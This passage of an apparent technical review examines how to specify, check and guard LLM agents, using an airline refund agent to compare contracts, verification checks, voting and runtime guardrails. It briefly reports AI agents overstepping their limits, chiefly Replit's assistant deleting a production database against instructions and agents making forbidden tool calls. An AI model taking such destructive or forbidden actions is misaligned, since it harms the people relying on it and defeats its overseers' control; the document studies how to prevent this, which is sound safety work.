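| Taking the action | The agent pays a refund when the airline owes nothing |
| Taking it too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the booking system confirms the change |
| Continuing too long or stopping too soon | Not applicable, since a refund is a single action |

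Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe action in five parts, shown here for the refund: the controller (the airline agent), the type (issues too early), the action (a refund), the context (before the booking system confirms the change) and the hazard (refunds don't match the booking). The context is essential because an action that was unsafe in every context would not belong in the design.

Reversing the unsafe action gives a constraint: the agent must not issue a refund before the booking system confirms the change. To make it checkable, the developer has to name the data that settle the question. For a change c and an amount a, the agent may issue a refund only if

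- the booking system's own record lists c as confirmed,
- the payment service has no earlier refund for c, and
- a = old fare − new fare − change fee.

In the earlier example, the refund a is €220 − €160 − €25 = €35. A program can check all three conditions without interpreting anything the agent wrote, so the harness can enforce the rule at runtime. The causes in step 4 also lead to requirements for other components. For instance, the booking tool must return different codes for "received" and "confirmed". The fee must come from current rules, because with last year's fee of €0 the formula would approve a refund of €60.

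Reversing a hazard doesn't always produce such a precise constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI systems, and one of its constraints requires safeguards to match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. No program could check that from a log, so developers would have to break it down much further.

The rule against early refunds also doesn't help a passenger who never gets her money. She needs a rule that requires the agent to act, and Doshi and colleagues put required actions on a "mustlist". They also have a blocklist for forbidden sequences, an allowlist for those that need no approval, and a category for actions that the user must confirm. A required action needs a deadline, because without one an agent could delay payment forever and never break the rule. The airline might require the agent to pay the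 refund within ten minutes of the confirmed change, or hand the case to staff.

Doshi and colleagues tested their calendar rules in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible run of a formal model up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and allow useful work. But they tested only a model of the agent and haven't yet built the software to enforce the rules on real tool calls. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the rules allow the email if nobody marks the appointment as private.

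### Contracts compared with thresholds

Song wants developers to decide before deployment when an agent must hand over control, and relies on written rules for this. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) makes the same recommendation but relies on a numerical threshold.

Song's behaviour contract adapts design by contract, a 1980s method in which programmers attach explicit conditions to each part of a program. In Song's version, the starting conditions specify the evidence the agent needs and the authority the person asking must have. The required result becomes a set of acceptable outcomes, since an agent can reach a good result in several ways. Conditions that must always hold become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces. Each rule has a permanent number and needs at least one scenario and one automatic check, from which testers can derive test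 cases.

The evidence for Song's method is thin, and none of it shows that an agent with a contract fails less often than one without. One case study is a small program that divides a demand for electricity between two data centres and uses no language model. When the record for one centre was missing, a conventional version treated that centre's capacity as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence. Song states that the numbers in the other case study are invented, and acknowledges that there is stronger evidence for Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, a related framework with software that enforces its rules.

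Almohammadi and colleagues calculate an index of "regret" from the agent's interactions with its user:

index = min(1, 0.1 × e^(0.15n) × S / T)

Here n is the number of recent prompts the agent has sent, S combines the user's slowness to respond, refusals and abandoned interactions, and T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1. By default, the agent must reconsider its approach when the index reaches 0.6, and a person takes over at a higher threshold. In an example from elderly care, a resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of five, which contributes to an S of 1.58. After five prompts, with T at 0.6, the index is 0.56, just below the first threshold.

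They define regret as a comparison between the chosen action and a better alternative, but their formula doesn't include one. It mostly measures whether the user is losing patience. A passenger who is about to receive €60 instead of €35 will probably agree at once, so the index would stay low.

Almohammadi and colleagues ran 100 simulations with invented interaction data. When the simulated sensors froze, their method had a silent failure rate of 0%, compared with 96% for a method that relied only on those sensors, so the result follows largely from the set-up.

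Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the index to recorded runs of seven models on 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. Refusal rates rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rates for the other five models, which initially refused less than 7% of requests, changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. They conclude that the method strengthens a model's existing safety training but can't replace it. However, they scored those five models by searching chat replies for words of refusal, which doesn't test whether an agent would have used a harmful tool.

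The test's design weakens even the positive results. Almohammadi and colleagues replaced the user's response time with a severity score for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. If the user never refuses or abandons an interaction, the index reaches 0.6 at about the second tool call for cybercrime and the seventh or eighth for copyright. In effect, the method limits the number of tool calls once somebody has labelled the request as harmful. A deployed agent wouldn't have that label, and the results don't show how many legitimate requests the limit would block.

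Written rules are the better choice for the airline. Staff can debate a €100 refund limit and a tester can check it, whereas a regret score of 0.6 has no clear connection to a wrong refund.

### Can anyone specify an open-ended task?

S limits the final state, the individual actions and the budget, but lets the agent choose the steps. Developers can therefore write a specification even when they can't predict the steps, which is when they choose agents. Suppose the airline asks an agent to find out why bookings fell in March. The airline can't write the answer in advance, but it can give the agent read-only access to sales data, forbid it to contact customers, allow it two hours, and require it to supply the query behind every figure.

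The goal is harder to specify because no program can decide whether an explanation of the fall in bookings is good. If an analyst can judge the explanation, the agent's report can be advisory, and the airline acts on it only after the analyst accepts it. If nobody can judge it, the Agency Justification Record rules out an agent. An agent is therefore best suited to work where the steps can't be fixed in advance but somebody can check the result.

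The objection is stronger against general-purpose agents. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a specific task because a wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to write, and Song doubts that contracts would help much with creative work or companionship. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" shows the difficulty, because somebody would have had to imagine that action to prohibit it. A list of permitted changes would have blocked it anyway, but it would also block harmless actions that nobody thought to include.

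Some requirements will become clear only in use. Song suggests comparing every production run with the contract and sending unfamiliar cases to experts, who may then add a rule. The agent, or any program that tunes it, must not change the criteria people use to judge the agent. Song's smallest useful version is one contract for one consequential decision, with roughly 8 to 20 scenarios. The airline could start with the refund decision.

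## How can a design catch errors between steps?

Engineers often set a reliability target for a whole system and divide it among the parts. This is called reliability allocation. Suppose the airline wants 99% of bookings to go right. If the eight steps are independent and share the target equally, each must succeed 99.87% of the time (0.99^(1/8)), as mentioned earlier, so each may fail about once in 800 bookings.

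The steps needn't share the allowed error equally. If the agent can read the fare rules with only 99.5% accuracy, the other seven steps each need 99.93%. If any step is less than 99% accurate, the agent can't reach the target however much the other steps improve. An agent with 95% accuracy at every step would have to cut its errors by a factor of 40. Better models may achieve part of that reduction, and a design can also catch errors before the next step builds on them.

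### What a checker and a retry can add

Suppose the harness checks the result of every step. The checker catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct result, and allows one retry. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and the checker catches 40 of the wrong ones. If retries are as accurate as first attempts, 38 of those 40 succeed, and the step's accuracy rises to 98.8%. If only half of the retries succeed, it rises to 97%. In general,

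step accuracy = p + (1 − p) × c × r

where p is the accuracy of the first attempt, c the share of errors caught, and r the share of retries that succeed. Over eight steps:

- without a checker, 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%
- with retries as good as first attempts, 0.988⁸ ≈ 91%
- with half of the retries succeeding, 0.97⁸ ≈ 78%

The lower figure may be more realistic, since SWE-agent's chance of completing an edit fell to 57% after a failed attempt.

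The checker can also examine the retry and pass the case to staff if it rejects that too. If it also catches 80% of errors in the retries, the bookings end as follows.

| Outcome | No checker | Retries as good as first attempts | Half of retries succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 91% | 78% |
| Handed to staff | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Wrong, and nobody notices | 34% | 8% | 10% |

Poor retries mostly create more work for staff, while most errors that reach passengers are ones the checker missed. Even a perfect checker with a single retry would get only 98% of bookings right, short of the 99% target, because 5% of the retries would fail.

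Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because most results are correct. If the checker also rejected 5% of correct results, more than half of its rejections would be false alarms. If each retry then had a 50% chance of success and the harness accepted every retry's result, accuracy per step would fall to 94.6%, which is lower than with no checker. For an agent with 99% accuracy per step, 86% of the same checker's rejections would be false alarms, so a better agent needs a more precise checker.

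These calculations assume independent steps, but real errors tend to cluster. For example, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that a wrong classification in value-added tax can distort later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. A retry also can't undo a refund, so the check on step 8 has to come before the payment.

### The V-model

A checker needs something to compare a result with. The V-model, a standard scheme in software engineering, provides this by pairing each level of a system's design with a test of the same scope. Unit tests check one component against its detailed design, integration tests check how the components fit together, and acceptance tests check whether the whole system meets its requirements. A failed test then indicates the level at which the mistake occurred.

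*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) applies the scheme to agents. It starts from ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and decides for itself when it has finished. VReAct adds a check for each of three levels.

| Level | What it specifies | Paired check | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What would satisfy the request | Acceptance: the final result | The refund matches what the airline owes for the flight the passenger chose |
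| Decomposition | The subtasks, their order and the data they pass on | Integration: the intermediate results together | The fare rules belong to the type of ticket in the booking |
| Step | One tool, one argument and the expected type of result | Unit: a single result | The fee lookup returned an amount in euros |

The integration check catches errors that no unit check can. In one run, the agent had to name the son of a navigator. The navigator had explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly placed Esparza's birth in Guadalajara, Mexico. The next subtask in its plan was to find a navigator linked to that region, and the agent returned the wrong man. The subtask after that was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" from the previous step, but that step had returned a person. Each result had the expected type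 and came from a retrieved paragraph, so every unit check passed. A simple comparison of the type returned (person) with the type the next subtask needed (region) would have exposed the faulty plan.

Afoud and Wu set four conditions for a check to count as verification. A separate component must make the verdict. The harness must enforce the verdict, so that the agent can't treat it as advice. Each check must cover exactly one level. After a set number of rejections, the agent must abstain and name the level that failed. If a unit check fails, the agent repeats one step. If an integration check fails, it revises the plan and discards only the work that depended on the faulty part. If the agent abstains, an airline employee who takes over the case would read that the fare rules didn't match the booking, instead of that the agent had run out of time.

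Each check has up to two parts. A gate is a deterministic check written in code, such as a test of whether a fee is a number. A judge is a language-model call used for questions that a gate can't settle, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. The gate runs first because it needs no model calls, but it misses any error that its rule doesn't cover. For example, a gate that tests only for a number would accept a fee of €0 from last year's page.

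### What the VReAct pilot found

Afoud and Wu tested part of the design on five questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several linked lookups. Each of the five needed four lookups among 20 paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. All five configurations of the design used the same small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and made 47 runs in total.

| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
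|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Without verification, the agent never ended a run itself. In the first pass, all ten runs reached the 12-step limit without an answer. In the second pass, Afoud and Wu removed the limit, and in all ten runs the agent repeated the same tool call until the model provider cut it off. With gates and no planner, the agent answered in eight of ten runs and abstained in two.

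This striking contrast rests on very little evidence. Afoud and Wu set the model's temperature to zero and report that, in both ten-run configurations with gates, the second pass reproduced the first exactly. Eight successes in ten runs therefore means four questions out of five. The single success with gates and a planner doesn't fit that account, since two identical passes would give an even number of successes.

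The pilot also doesn't show that verification caused the improvement, because the configurations with gates had loop controls as well. One of these controls stopped the agent from executing the same call twice. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might have prevented the endless repetition, and they plan to test gates and loop controls separately.

Eight of the nine corrections came from the gates' 24 rejections. The other came from the judges' three rejections, after an agent submitted a literal placeholder as its answer. Afoud and Wu later wrote a gate for that error in three lines of code. They suggest running a judge during development and writing a gate for each error it repeatedly catches, which seems a good use of judges even if the pilot's numbers don't replicate.

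Judges would probably be more necessary with a more capable model. No agent in the pilot gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot didn't test whether the checks could catch one. In exploratory runs with larger models, unverified agents did finish, and on harder questions they sometimes gave fluent answers that the evidence didn't support. Some of these answers were rejected only by the judge.

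Planning made the results worse. Runs that executed a plan succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts, while runs without one succeeded in 12 of 15. Four subtasks shared 12 steps, so each had enough for one search, one reading and one answer, but not for a second search. A wrong answer to one subtask also carried over to the next, and the pilot didn't include the integration check that might have stopped it. The judge of plans didn't help, because it rejected all five plans it was given for not guaranteeing what a search would return, which no plan could do.

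### When extra stages help

Larger comparisons also show that extra structure helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Reasoning With a Star* (Lee, Spiewak and Walsh, 2025) tested several designs, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro. One was a short loop that plans, answers and criticises its answer. Another borrowed from systems engineering and tracked requirements and assumptions across a team of expert agents.

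| Benchmark | Short critique loop | Requirement tracking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.4% | 86.4% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Physics of the Sun | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.7% | 63.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that complexity "must be earned, not assumed". They suggest that requirement tracking helps when an answer must meet explicit constraints, such as tests, units or a required format. The software results fit that explanation. The advantage in solar physics is only about four questions out of 158.

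Checks of form are also easier to get right than checks of meaning. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into formal models of a machine, such as an underwater vehicle. Each stage's output must pass a check, and a repair agent tries to correct failures up to a retry limit. Across three language models, several agents sharing the work reliably produced more syntactically valid output than a single agent. Whether the output was more accurate in meaning depended on the language model.

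*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a judge after every tool call. The judge checks whether the call completed its task, used the right arguments, ran properly and respected the constraints. If it rejects the call, the agent returns to its planner, up to three times. The system outperformed three larger commercial models by an average of 6% on five benchmarks, but it also changes how the agent finds and calls tools, so that result doesn't show how much the judge contributed. By default, the same 8-billion-parameter model plans, acts and judges, which raises the question of whether a model can usefully check its own work.

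### A model checking its own work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two, raising the number of wrong answers from 9 to 22. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

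Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4 improved to 97.5% on the mathematics problems, because the key prevented it from changing correct answers. Without the key, the models behaved like the checker described above, with false alarms and poor retries.

These models are now old, and newer tests give a more detailed picture. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed 14 open models the same error in two ways, either in the user's message or as the beginning of the model's own answer. None of the models had training in extended reasoning. Tsui defines the blind spot as

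1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The average blind spot was 64.5%. With a blind spot that large, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error would reach it only 28% of the time when the error was presented as its own. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it, much like the agents that ignored evidence in their context. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

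Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, and training on about 5,300 examples of corrections reduced it by 76.0%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists other training methods that improve self-correction, but notes that none of them explains why producing a text makes a model less able to detect errors in it.

An agent may still miss most of its own errors when the harness presents its work as somebody else's. Most of the errors Tsui tested were ones he had inserted. When he took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A fresh context requires few extra resources and helps somewhat, but a model that got something wrong will often get it wrong again when it checks.

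Afoud and Wu give the same explanation for their judges' poor performance, since their judges and agents were the same model. They propose either using a stronger model as the judge or asking the judge only narrow questions about evidence that the harness supplies. Under the second approach, the airline's harness could give the judge the current fare rules and the passenger's ticket, but not the agent's calculation, and ask which fee applies.

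### When different models make the same mistake

Using a different model as the checker should help if the two models make different mistakes. If two models each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the second model is wrong half the time when the first is, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 that 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because several programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

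Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark several good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

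Shared errors also make models less reliable as judges. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. An airline that tests its refund checker only against another model's answers could therefore overestimate how well the checker works.

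Taking the majority answer from many models doesn't reliably catch errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The study attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably contributed too.

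Voting works on a question only if the correct answer is the most likely one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, as the number of independent votes grows, the most common answer converges on the most likely one, even if it is wrong. With two possible answers, a majority of three votes is right 65% of the time if each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but only 35% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

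The airline therefore can't tell from an average accuracy whether voting would help. Suppose its agent reads fare rules correctly 95% of the time. Voting would remove nearly all of the errors if the agent errs at random on any ticket, but none if it always misreads one type that makes up 1 in 20 tickets. *DIANOIA* (2026) adds that voting also helps little when a correct answer can take many forms. For example, five sampled programs may all work but differ in their text, so there's no majority.

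### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from a task that meets these conditions well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. An agent that made one mistake per thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

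Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate model call. It works as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results.
3. The harness discards the response if it is too long or badly formatted.
4. The harness repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other.
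5. It accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next call.

If each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle. For an error rate of one in a thousand:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error |
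|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about a thousand here, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. This result requires short steps. If each call had to produce many moves, two responses would rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

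Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle once with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, accepting each move once it led by three votes. The system made every move correctly. Few moves needed more than three votes, so the first three votes on each move accounted for nearly all the cost.

Even so, the votes weren't fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the harness repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Responses longer than about 700 tokens (the units of text a model processes) were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding suspicious responses therefore helped mainly by removing errors that tended to coincide. One move still needed 18 votes. In the sample responses for its two wrong candidates, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a peg for the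 top one. If that misreading had been more likely than the correct reading, a wrong move would have won the vote and the whole run would have failed.

The experiment also shows how much voting depends on knowing the right decomposition. The strategy in the prompt reduces every move to two rules: if the smallest disk didn't move last time, move it one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could follow these rules without a language model. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, and they leave discovering a strategy to future work. In a preliminary test, a version that also voted on how to divide the problem reached its 95% target when multiplying six-digit numbers.

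Few agent tasks are already divided so neatly into subtasks. In the question about Esparza's birthplace, the subtask itself was wrong, and voting would only have made the answer to it more reliable. In the airline example, each step would also have to receive everything it needs from the step before. The harness could run several model calls to find which change fee applies and wait until one answer leads by three votes, but if every call used last year's page, they would all return €0.

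## What can guardrails and recovery mechanisms prevent?

Checks between steps will miss some errors, so developers also limit what an agent can do when it is wrong. A guardrail blocks, alters or escalates an action at runtime, whatever the agent intends, but it doesn't establish that the agent's work is correct. If the airline caps automatic refunds at €100, the agent can't pay a refund of €2,000, but it can still pay €60 when the airline owes €35. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes the same gap in software repair, where an edit can comply with every policy and still be premature because the agent hasn't established that the code needs it.

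Wang and colleagues give a rough estimate of this gap. In their 95 failed runs, the annotator judged that runtime rules on the agent's actions would have applied to the error in 30 runs, but were the most direct remedy in only three. Guardrails on actions have little to stop when the only damage is a wrong answer, and in 92 of the 95 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system. The airline could therefore expect more from its guardrails.

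### What each kind of guardrail observes

| Guardrail | What it observes | What it could stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and sandboxes | The agent's credentials and the resource it tries to reach | Opening another passenger's booking | Misuse of a resource the agent may reach |
| Schema validation | The form of a tool call: names, types, allowed values | A refund of "thirty-five" | A well-formed call with the wrong amount |
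| Rule engine | The proposed action, current data and sometimes earlier actions | A refund before the booking system confirms the change | Anything that no rule covers |
| Model-based filter | Text or actions, as another model interprets them | A promise that the airline's policy doesn't allow | Errors that look normal, or that both models make |
| Human approval | The summary on the person's screen | A change to the wrong flight | Whatever the summary omits or the person doesn't read |

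Four existing systems fit these categories. According to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), Progent restricts which tools an agent can use, AgentSpec applies rules to individual tool calls, GuardAgent uses a second model to supervise the agent, and LlamaGuard classifies content.

An instruction in the prompt is text that the model reads before it chooses an action. It can make a harmful action less likely but can't block it, so it is not a guardrail. Rabanser and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Such a deletion remains possible as long as the agent's credentials allow it. With credentials that couldn't delete production data, the same decision would have produced only an error message. Doshi and colleagues therefore want something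 independent of the agent to intercept each tool call and enforce the rules.

### One rule at runtime

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the condition under which it applies) and an enforcement (what happens then). Their first example makes an agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. In the same form, the airline could enforce its rule against early refunds:

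```
rule @no_early_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !change_confirmed
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the agent has requested the change in step 7, and the booking system has only acknowledged the request. The agent then proposes a €35 refund. Before the payment service receives anything, the harness checks the booking system's record, finds the change unconfirmed, and ends the run.

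The language also lets the harness ask a person to approve the action, run a fixed action such as alerting staff, or tell the model which rule it has broken so that it can plan a different action. Stopping is the bluntest choice here because the change may go through a minute later and leave the passenger without her refund.

A small mistake in writing a rule can disable it. AgentSpec applies a rule only if all of its conditions hold. If the developer listed "change not confirmed", "refund already paid" and "amount incorrect" under one check, the harness would block only a refund that had all three problems. The airline needs three separate rules, or one function that returns true if any of the problems exists.

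A rule about a single action can't express every policy. *VIGIL* (2026) evaluates rules over the whole sequence of tool calls, such as a requirement that one action come before another. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates whether a run is heading for a violation, so the harness can intervene earlier. Its tests covered embodied agents and autonomous driving.

### How well runtime rules work

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The rules prevented every violation in eight driving scenarios that had led to traffic violations. With the rules, a simulated household robot stopped carrying out hazardous instructions in all ten categories tested, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

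The researchers report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe cases for an agent that writes and runs code. In their detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The rate exceeds 90% only if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw in question. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false, even though every request in the test was meant to be risky.

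They also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow, for example protecting only the system files named in the prompt's examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant. Models can also write rules during a conversation. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the agent's own model compiles them from the policy or the user's brief, though the rules vary somewhat between compilations.

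Two studies from 2026 tested rules on customer service tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu) used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Some of the benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, so a cancellation goes through even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, an older small model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. Reddy and colleagues added four gates that checked each proposed write against the policy and the current database. Average success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

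The gates also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2, raising its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. Although its instructions included the policy, the gates blocked at least one write in 43 of its 250 runs. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, and nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 experiment. Reddy and colleagues based the gates on the policy for the same tasks they tested, and they didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well.

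In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a rule engine in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved that it allows an action only if the written policy permits it. Across retail, airline and telecom tasks, five small and mid-sized Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls without the guardrail and none with it. The proof doesn't show that the written policy is complete, and the researchers formalised only the parts of the policy that software can enforce on tool calls.

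Here the guardrail didn't raise the success rate. The rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when a blocked agent was told only that its call had not gone through, and to 70.9% when the agent was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint. The second drop is small enough to be due to chance. The result probably differs from Reddy and colleagues' because the guardrail had less to prevent here. A guardrail improves success only by blocking actions that would have ruined a run, and agents made the forbidden calls in only 28 of about 1,390 unguarded runs.

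Only 5.5% of blocked actions later went ahead in a permitted form without the hint, and 9.1% did with it. Many of the blocked actions should never have gone ahead, but some agents just repeated the call. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. Sankar and colleagues also searched for small corrections to calls that the policy had denied because of a wrong value, and found a permitted version for 88 of 252. Most of the permitted versions sent a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search after the tests, so they don't know how much it would have helped the agents.

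Developers also have to decide what happens when a guardrail breaks. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the action through, while Sankar and colleagues' program blocks it. If its guardrail broke, the airline could reasonably let flight searches through but block refunds.

### Guarding the actions that change something

*SABER* (2025) provides evidence for concentrating guardrails on state-changing actions. The study compared runs by Qwen3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on τ-bench with a correct reference run for each task. It measured how much each run differed from the reference in the number of state-changing actions and, separately, in the number of other actions. It then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference affected the odds of success.

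According to the paper's introduction, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. Other differences cut them by less than 10%. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, or odds of four to one, a 92% cut in the odds reduces that chance to 24%, while a 10% cut reduces it to 78%. The paper gives different ranges elsewhere, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but its lowest figure for a state-changing action, 55%, is still far above its highest for any other action, 19%.

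This contrast arises partly because τ-bench scores the final database, which an extra write usually spoils and an extra search can't. The regression also shows where errors take effect, which may not be where they begin. An agent that misreads the fare rules in step 3 may cancel a ticket in step 7 that it should have kept, and the regression would attribute the failure to the cancellation. The cancellation is still a good place for a guardrail, because the harness can block it before the misreading does any damage. State-changing actions make up only 14% to 18% of steps.

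The SABER method has three parts:

- Before a state-changing action, a second model describes the proposed call in plain language and asks the user to confirm it.
- The harness reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before such an action.
- The harness summarises older parts of the conversation and keeps only those relevant to the current request.

The table shows the gains on the original tasks, averaged over three runs.

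| Model | Airline, percentage points | Retail, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.3 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | +14.0 | +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.7 | +5.0 |

On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3's success rate rose from 58.5% to 78.2%. Confirmations and reminders each contributed about ten percentage points. Using the Thinking model as the second model too gave only half the gain of pairing it with a Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions.

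These gains depend on a cooperative user. Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the customer, and a simulated customer never gets impatient or approves a request without reading it. The results therefore show how well confirmation can work when the user considers every request.

### What false alarms cost

Even a guardrail with a low false-alarm rate can interrupt most long runs. If it wrongly blocks 2% of steps and these errors are independent, a 50-step run has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of avoiding them all. The other 64% of runs are wrongly interrupted at least once. To reduce that share to 5%, the guardrail could wrongly block no more than about one step in 1,000.

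Checking fewer steps is an easier way to reduce false alarms than perfecting the guardrail. If 16% of steps change something, a 50-step run has eight such steps, and checking only those with the same 2% false-alarm rate interrupts 15% of runs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) found that many false alarms came from lookups, and exempts tools that only read the user's own data. The airline could also exempt flight searches, but not every lookup, because opening another passenger's booking breaches privacy even if the agent changes nothing.

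False alarms are often spread unevenly. Reddy and colleagues counted a gate's block as false if the correct solution included the blocked write. They audited the four gates in the main test and a fifth.

| Gate | Writes blocked | Correctly blocked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation allowed | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Record read before the write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
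| Basic economy rules | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger number unchanged | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The gates were right 80% of the time overall, although the baggage gate was almost always wrong. Such a gate interrupts fewer runs than random alarms would, but because it is deterministic, it will block an ordinary baggage request however often the agent retries. An airline should therefore count correct and false blocks separately for each rule, and withdraw any rule that mostly blocks legitimate requests.

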